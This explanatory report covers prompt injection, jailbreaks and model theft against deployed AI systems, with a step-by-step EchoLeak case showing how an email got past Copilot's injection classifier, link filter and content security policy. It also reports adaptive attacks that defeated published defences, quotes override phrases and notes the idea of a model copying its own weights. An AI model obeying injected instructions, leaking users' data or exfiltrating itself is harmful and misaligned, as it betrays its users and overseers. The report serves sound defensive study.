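# Prompt injection and model theft as threats to deployed AI systems, and how national cyber policy classifies them

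## What the attacks are and what they are aimed at

Prompt injection and model theft are attacks on deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction, for instance by hiding an order in an email that an AI assistant will read. In model theft, an attacker copies the file that contains the model or collects enough of its answers to build an imitation. Security specialists usually discuss both alongside jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer set it up to refuse. Most of the systems at risk run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text one piece at a time.

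Governments classify these attacks with terms that predate them, and much of their policy on AI and cybersecurity instead concerns the use of AI to break into other computers.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A company that deploys a model surrounds it with software, and the two together make up the AI system.

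In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison uses the example of a personal assistant that can search someone's email and write and send messages. Its developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that explain the assistant's job and tools. The user adds a request, such as to find the latest email with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The software passes both texts to the model.

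The system then works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into steps. The software may fetch documents from a database, and the model may work through a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the details needed to run it. The software runs the tool and adds the result (in this case the text of some emails) to the model's input, and the model writes the next call. Many systems also keep a memory that carries notes from one session to another. An AI system that acts through tools like this, with little human input, is called an agent.

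These texts do not all deserve the same trust. Wang and colleagues count the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, since nobody on the agent's side controls what a web page or a stranger's email contains. They label fetched documents and training data "partially trusted" because most researchers assume both are safe, but some attacks start there. An ordinary program would take these inputs through separate channels, but an agent puts them all into one text, with labels between them, which the model processes as a single sequence.

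Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks enter through the user's request, while indirect prompt injection enters through anything the system fetches or receives. An injected instruction can stay in the system's memory and cause harm through its tools. Attackers can steal a model's weights by targeting the machines that store them, or extract the model using its answers.

### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the attack succeeds even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. This is indirect prompt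 injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model to override the developer's.

The trick works because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Nothing in that process separates instructions from the material to work on. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

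In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of prompt injection on Twitter using GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The prompt asked for a translation into French, but the text to be translated contained an order to output a taunt instead. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste visitors' input into database commands. The attacker types input that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the way such models work.

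Willison says that he named prompt injection but did not invent it. The AI security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and disclosed this that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events and credits Jon Cefalu with the May report. On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and users soon used prompt injection to make it reveal its standing instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

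All of these attackers typed to the model themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, email them to the victim's assistant, or put them in a snippet that a user will copy and paste. The instructions can be invisible to people or embedded in an image, and they can be as short as a single command to fetch a longer set from somewhere else.

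Greshake and colleagues then described what an attacker could gain. A hijacked assistant can send out private data, give a false summary of a document, recommend a fraudulent site or become useless. If the assistant copies the injected text into its memory, the attack continues in later sessions. An email assistant can also forward the text to other people's assistants, spreading the attack like a computer worm. They found that the attacker often only had to state a goal, and the model filled in the details. Their worked examples showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they succeed.

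### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Greshake and colleagues describe two early methods: inventing a scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions, and pretending to switch on a "developer mode" that bypasses them.

Willison has argued since 2024 for keeping jailbreaks and prompt injection distinct. By Willison's definition, prompt injection requires software that joins trusted text with untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak requires only a user and a model with safety training. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may embarrass the company that runs it or, at worst, get help with a crime, whereas a prompt injection against an email assistant harms its user, who has done nothing unusual. The distinction also matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a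 napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story but let through an email that asks for the latest sales figures. Such an email is hard to catch because forwarding sales figures is ordinary office work, and the request is an attack only because of who sent it.

Many writers draw the line between prompt injection and jailbreaking elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues themselves counted getting around content restrictions as prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines the term broadly enough to include a user asking a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, and the 2025 version broadened the description and separated direct from indirect injection more clearly. An author at Learn Prompting, a teaching site, once treated jailbreaking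 as a kind of prompt injection but dropped that view after an online discussion that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake. Wang and colleagues left jailbreak papers out of their survey.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are confused partly because they overlap in deployed systems. Developers often write safety rules into the standing instructions, so a user who overrides those rules carries out both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. Attackers can also use jailbreaking techniques to get past the AI filters that some developers install against injection. Counts of "prompt injection attacks" in two reports may therefore cover different things.

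### Taking the model

An outsider can steal the weights by breaking into the machines that hold them, and an insider can copy them. Either way, the thief can run the model without the owner's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. The US National Security Agency advises organisations that use AI to limit access to the weights, according to PYMNTS's *NSA Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks, Urges Businesses to Bolster Defenses*.

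In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and studies the answers, either to work out some of its parameters or to reproduce its abilities. This requires no break-in. The usual way to reproduce abilities is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but distillation counts as extraction when the owner of the original model has forbidden it.

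The word "exfiltration" has at least three meanings in writing about AI. In security writing, model exfiltration means theft of the weights by outsiders or insiders. Willison, like many others who write about assistants, uses "exfiltration" to mean an injected system sending private data to an attacker. AI safety researchers also use it to mean a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control.

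### What the attacks violate

Information security sorts harms by three properties, which US law defines in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure, including for personal and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

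Weight theft is a clear breach of confidentiality. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the injection itself doesn't change the weights or the stored emails. It changes the system's behaviour, and through that whatever the system writes, sends or deletes. Researchers mostly classify this as an attack on integrity. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and put 30 under integrity, four under confidentiality and two under availability. Both availability papers cover attacks on the model's step-by-step reasoning. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, and real attackers may care more about data. The categories also overlap in practice, since an attacker who wants an agent's data usually has to hijack the agent first.

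| Attack | Access needed | Property violated | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user's ordinary access | Integrity; confidentiality if instructions or data leak | The company running the system |
| Indirect prompt injection | None to the system, only a place to leave text that it will read | Integrity first, then often confidentiality or availability | The user, and people whose data the system can reach |
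| Jailbreak | A user's ordinary access | Integrity of the model's behaviour | The developer's reputation; victims of whatever the model helps with |
| Weight theft | Entry to the machines holding the file, or an insider's rights | Confidentiality | The owner; others if the thief misuses the model |
| Model extraction | Ordinary access, usually with many queries | Confidentiality of proprietary information | The owner |

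### Weakness, vulnerability, threat and incident

Policy documents also differ in what they classify. Some list weaknesses, while others list vulnerabilities, threats or incidents. In everyday speech, people use these four words to mean much the same thing.

A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. NIST's *weakness* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes this definition from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw. A vulnerability is a weakness in an actual system that someone could exploit, on the most common wording in NIST's *vulnerability* entry. SQL injection has a number in the weakness catalogue, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains, while a vulnerability in one product receives a separate identifier, a CVE, once it is public. A threat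 is a circumstance or event that could do harm, though NIST's *threat* entry also records a publication that uses the word for the likelihood of harm. An incident has already happened or is about to. NIST repeats the wording of US law, which covers anything that jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority, and any violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy.

The weakness behind prompt injection is that language models have no boundary between instructions and data, and every product built on one shares it. A vulnerability belongs to a particular product, as with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft's office assistant. The threat is that someone will send such an email. The hijacking of the remote-work bot was an incident, and the AI Incident Database records it as one in *Report 2093*. Repairing a product removes the vulnerability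 but not the weakness. A duty to report incidents does not, by itself, cover a vulnerability that researchers find before any attacker does.

The second half of the legal definition matters for jailbreaks and extraction. A firm that distils a rival's model may have paid for every answer, so it is debatable whether it accessed information without authority. But if the terms of use forbid distillation, the firm has broken an acceptable-use policy, and on a plain reading that is enough for an incident. On the same reading, a jailbreak that reveals nothing secret is also an incident if it breaks the terms of use.

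### AI as target and AI as tool

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, separates three roles for AI: a tool for attack, a tool for defence and a target. A criminal who asks a model to find flaws in a hospital's software is using AI as a tool; the model works as built, and the hospital is the victim. A job applicant who hides text in a CV to manipulate the model screening it is attacking an AI system, and may do so without using any AI.

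The report adds that these roles are not mutually exclusive. An agent can be first the target of an attack and then the means of carrying it out. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, recounts an October 2024 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Claude Computer Use, a trial system from Anthropic that let a model operate a desktop computer. Rehberger made a web page that contained a request for the computer to download and launch a program. The agent did both, and the program gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. David C suggests estimating the damage in such cases by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

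Policies suited to one role can be useless for another. All five of the National Academies' key takeaways concern AI's effect on attack and defence in general, and threats to deployed AI systems have a separate chapter. Controlled access to advanced models and export controls on AI hardware are among the measures that, according to the report, might gain time. They could keep a capable tool from some attackers, but they don't protect an assistant that reads a hostile email, because the sender needs only an email account. Weight theft involves both problems, because the model is the target until the thief has the file and then becomes a tool that the owner's access controls no longer restrict.

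## EchoLeak: an email that made an office assistant leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could extract private data from an organisation by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw and contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

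### How the email reached the model

Before Copilot's model answers a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats and adds relevant material to the model's input. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email a mailbox that it searches. The boundary between the organisation and the outside world therefore failed as soon as the software retrieved a stranger's email alongside internal documents, as Ravia explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

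The attacker still had to get the email retrieved. Retrieval software commonly converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email on one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email for the software to split into passages. Each passage had a heading on a topic an employee might ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

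Microsoft screened untrusted text with a classifier trained to catch prompt injections before the model processed them. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot. The wording didn't distinguish the email from ordinary ones, since colleagues send each other instructions all day. Ravia adds that a good classifier needs a lot of training data and that good collections of real injections are scarce.

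The model's input contained both the email and the organisation's own data. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and put it into a web address. At this step, the boundary between outside instructions and inside data failed. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), and it is another case of the confused deputy. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources it cited to the employee.

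### How the data could leave

Copilot could not contact the attacker's server directly, but it could write an answer for the employee's browser to display. The answer could include a link with secret text in its address, which the server at that address would record when someone opened the link. To prevent this, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. In Markdown, the notation that the model uses for formatting, a link's address can come straight after the link text or appear separately under a label. Copilot's filter missed links written the second way, but the browser still accepted them.

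A user has to click a link, but browsers fetch images automatically, so Aim Labs used the labelled notation for an image. Another protection, the content security policy, limited the sites from which the browser could load images for the Copilot page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, so Aim Labs looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service would do so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such condition. The policy allowed the browser to contact Teams, which would then pass the request to the attacker's server with the secret inside.

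An attacker could obtain anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. Ravia describes EchoLeak as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia knew of no setting a customer could have changed to prevent the attack.

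Nobody is known to have been harmed by EchoLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not explain how Microsoft checked. The title of a scholarly case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" means only that the product was real, not that there was a victim. On this evidence, EchoLeak was a vulnerability with no known incident, so the European Union's duty to report exploited flaws would not apply to it.

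### What the databases recorded

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, as many software companies do for flaws in their own products. Microsoft's entry, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft also marked Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning that it runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it for everyone at once.

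A CVE entry usually also names a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Microsoft currently uses CWE-74, a broad entry for software that fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component will use. An older copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, the narrower entry for command injection. Both entries suit attacks like SQL injection, which rely on special characters. They fit the second half of EchoLeak, where the browser acted on link notation in the model's output, but fit the first half poorly because the email was ordinary English with no special characters to remove.

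MITRE's *CWE-1427*, which covers improper neutralisation of input used to prompt a language model, matches that half more closely. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, allows people to assign this entry to real vulnerabilities. Its CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check what a generative model produces, fits the missed links, and CWE-441, for confused deputies, fits the Teams service. But even CWE-1427 relies on an assumption from older kinds of injection, that a developer can neutralise the input. David C's doubts about a complete fix for prompt injection concern this assumption.

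Ravia wants narrower categories. Naming "stack overflow" as one type of buffer overflow, a larger family of memory errors, helped programmers develop a specific defence. Ravia hopes that "LLM scope violation" will do the same for attacks in which outside text directs the use of inside data. Aim Labs has a commercial interest in the idea, since it has built a protection around it. Willison (2025), commenting on the report, considered EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products. Willison argues that a system is exposed whenever it combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. If so, removing any one of the three would stop the attack, regardless of what it is called.

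The choice of category affects counts of these flaws. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, including one from October 2026 in GitLab, a platform for software developers. That flaw could have let a user insert content into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands in other users' names. Another list, vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, has 17, none of them in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Neither list is a reliable count of prompt injection flaws, because both leave out EchoLeak, which has a different CWE number, and the second includes a flaw in a Johnson Controls tool that concerns the order in which a program searches for files.

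### How severe it was

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while NIST rated it 7.5 (high) in its vulnerability database. Both agreed that the attack works over a network, is simple, and requires neither an account nor any action by the victim, which produces a subscore of 3.9 for ease of exploitation.

NIST and Microsoft disagreed about the impact. NIST decided that the attack only exposed data and did not reach beyond the flawed component, for an impact subscore of 3.6. Microsoft decided that it could also alter data slightly and that the damage spread to other components, for a subscore of 4.7. The formula adds the impact subscore to the exploitability subscore, which gives NIST's 7.5. When damage spreads to other components, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives Microsoft's 9.3 after rounding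 up. Whether damage has spread is hard to judge for an assistant, because the mailbox it searches could count either as part of the assistant or as a separate system.

A CVSS base score does not measure how likely an attack is or whether one has happened. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed exploitation separately and recorded "none" three days after the flaw became public. The EPSS system forecasts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 its forecast for EchoLeak was still 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of the flaws it covers, although Microsoft had finished the patch 18 months earlier.

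### What a patch can repair

EchoLeak depended on a chain of steps, so Microsoft could stop it by breaking any one of them, for example by making the filter recognise labelled links or stopping the Teams service from contacting unknown servers. Microsoft's CVE entry does not specify what it changed, but neither of these fixes would enable the model to separate instructions from data. An attacker who found another way to send the model instructions and another way to get data out could try again.

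Copilot has had similar flaws since. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced CVE-2026-42824, which has the same title as EchoLeak's entry. Microsoft classified it as command injection, reported that nobody had exploited it and said it had already fixed the flaw. It published no details of the attack, so prompt injection is likely but not certain. The severity score was 6.5, partly because the attack required some action by the victim. Microsoft also judged this time, as NIST had for EchoLeak, that the attack would not alter data or spread to other components.

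Researchers found another flaw, CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, they discovered it by repeatedly asking Copilot what kept a prompt from running until the user acted. They found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

Gavish, of Google's security staff, likewise writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on."

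### Injections on public web pages

EchoLeak came from a laboratory. To study prompt injection outside laboratories, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, reviewing similar matches together. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

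Searches of two other services, Censys and Shodan, which scan for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Khodayari and colleagues then grouped the injections by apparent purpose, and some fell into more than one group.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
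| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 injections tried to leak data, as EchoLeak did, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt. Most of the rest came from website owners trying to deter or expose the programs that collect their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator was responsible for about 81% of injections. Operators often put them in HTTP headers, technical information that servers send with a page but browsers do not display. People also copied from one another, so 54 templates accounted for 95% of the full collection. The most common was an order to return random numbers.

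Whether these count as attacks depends on who is judging. A publisher who writes "do not train on this content" into a page is stating a condition of use, while the company running the crawler may see an attempt to manipulate its system. The publisher's instruction and a request for passwords are both prompt injections mechanically.

The method is also more likely to find crude injections, because it searches for known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". It can miss an email like the one Aim Labs deliberately wrote to resemble office correspondence. Common Crawl also does not include private mailboxes. The figure of 13 is therefore poor evidence of how many people have tried something like EchoLeak.

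Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such injections work by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. A summariser that complies produces a bad summary, but the same injection could do more damage to an agent with access to email or payments. The trials did not include such agents.

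Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

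Google did not publish how many injections were behind this percentage, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google did not say whether it adjusted for this. Its researchers found few advanced attacks and concluded that criminals had not yet used the published research on a large scale, but the researchers expected this to change soon.

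### Later attempts and an incident

News reports from the following months describe more purposeful attempts. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). These findings show what attackers wrote or built, but do not establish that any agent paid or leaked anything.

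In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending such instructions itself. A developer was using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent when some requests returned, in place of the usual answer, a long block of English text with instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, its internet address, and the agent's own task and instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did. Unlike EchoLeak's email, which came from a stranger, these instructions arrived over an authenticated connection from the customer's chosen supplier, so a rule that trusted known senders would have let them through.

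The case of Cline, a coding assistant, went further. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. An attacker could put instructions in a report's title and get the agent to carry them out. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. By planting files there, an attacker could take over that process and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

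The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. The company withdrew the version after about eight hours. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, counted roughly 4,000 downloads by people and automated systems before the withdrawal.

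Cline found no stolen user data and described OpenClaw as harmless, though the installation was unauthorised. Cline implies, but does not state, that the attacker got the credential through prompt injection. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's code and denied trying it on the original. An unauthorised release therefore certainly happened, and prompt injection probably played a role in it.

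EchoLeak had no known victims but received a critical severity score, a CVE number and a CWE label. The Cline release put unwanted software on users' machines, but its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-9PPG-JX86-FQW7* (2026), rates the severity as low and has no CVE number or CWE label. The ratings measure different things, since EchoLeak's reflects what an attacker could have done, while Cline's describes a release whose contents were already known. The advisory attributes the release to a compromised credential and does not mention prompt injection, so anyone searching vulnerability databases for prompt injection would miss the Cline case.

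## Tests of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks

Microsoft's classifier let EchoLeak's email through because it was worded like ordinary office correspondence. Researchers keep finding that other defences also fail against attacks written to get around them, though they stop the attacks their designers knew about. The main exceptions are designs that restrict what an agent can do, but these often stop it from completing legitimate tasks too.

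### Four kinds of defence

Filters examine text on its way into or out of the model and remove or block anything that looks like an attack. Most are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Two filters instead rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the filter treats the text as an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time, but replaces the user's request with one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection rather than the user.

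A developer can also train the model itself to rank instructions by their source. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ranking, in which the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then any in a document or tool result. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use this approach, training a model on tasks whose data contains injections so that it learns to do the task and ignore the injections.

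Marking untrusted text requires no model training. In spotlighting, the software puts markers around each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between the markers. In a related method, prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request.

Filters, training and marking all depend on a model's learned behaviour, so none gives a firm guarantee, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out. Other designs put the limits outside the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out their underlying principle, which is that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Progent, for example, uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list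 of permitted tool calls, which ordinary rule-based software then enforces. ROPE tracks the source of each sensitive detail in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if the detail came from untrusted text.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. In the new tests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

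The new tests used stronger, adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works, change their attacks to suit it, and spend considerable computing power searching for one that succeeds. Cryptographers have assumed this kind of opponent since the nineteenth century. Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it.

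The automated attacks repeated four steps: propose text, score how close it came to the goal, select the most promising attempts, and use them to propose new ones. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case. Another attack used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model itself by rewarding its better attempts.

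Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, chat and travel bookings. Some of the tool results contain injections. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's own fixed attack, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
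| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Filter with a hidden test | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as with no defence. Filters remove harmless text that resembles an instruction, and the agent may need that text.

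Defences that rely on training did no better. Meta SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. It beat Data Sentinel by redefining the task without disturbing the secret key. Against defences built to stop jailbreaks, it succeeded in 98% of cases for RPO, an automatically optimised safety prompt, and 100% for Circuit Breakers, a training method.

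Some of the attacks succeeded by exploiting how the defence worked. Prompt sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so the attack presented its own task as a step that the agent had to finish first. MELON looks for tool calls that also occur when the agent is only summarising, so the attack included an instruction to ignore the injected task in that case. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, knowledge of MELON's design raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

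The attackers had help that a real attacker might lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The results also varied with the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, and the search attack's success rate ranged from 47% with spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce high rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and their rates do not predict how often attacks on a deployed product would succeed.

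### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Entrants typed injections into a web page and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the search attack, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search.

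Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. These success rates are a poor measure of the defences themselves, because they depend on who took part. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against the agent with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% against the same agent without it.

Attackers may be able to use a coding assistant instead of a crowd or a specially built search. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes tests in which assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to it. These raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps in advance.

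### The 2026 tests

In most benchmarks, the user's request fully determines what the agent must do. Wang and colleagues argue that this overstates the performance of defences that make an agent ignore what it reads. They surveyed 41 defence papers and judged that the defences in 34 of them could not handle tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent finds along the way. They built a benchmark of such tasks, called AgentPI, and ran eight defences on it with GPT-4o-mini.

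Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. They did little against attacks that changed an account number, faked the condition in an if-then request, or corrupted a calculation. In those cases, the agent made a tool call that the user's task allowed, but with the wrong content or for the wrong reason.

The defences also differed in speed. Task Shield, which uses another model to check that each action serves the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent, and MELON took 1.9 times as long. Progent was faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused many requests early, and the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. Marking methods added little or no time but gave little protection. Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the eight defences combined high trustworthiness (which they define as security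 together with explainable decisions), high utility and low latency. They tested only one model, which was old by 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less help than Nasr and colleagues did. The attacker did not know which defence it faced and learned only how many times each injection succeeded. Over six rounds, a language model looked at the best attempts so far, guessed why the others had failed and wrote a new one. Each injection also had to work for several different user requests, because someone who plants text on a web page can't know what task an agent will be doing when it reads the page. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini in three of AgentDojo's settings: banking, workplace chat and travel.

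| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
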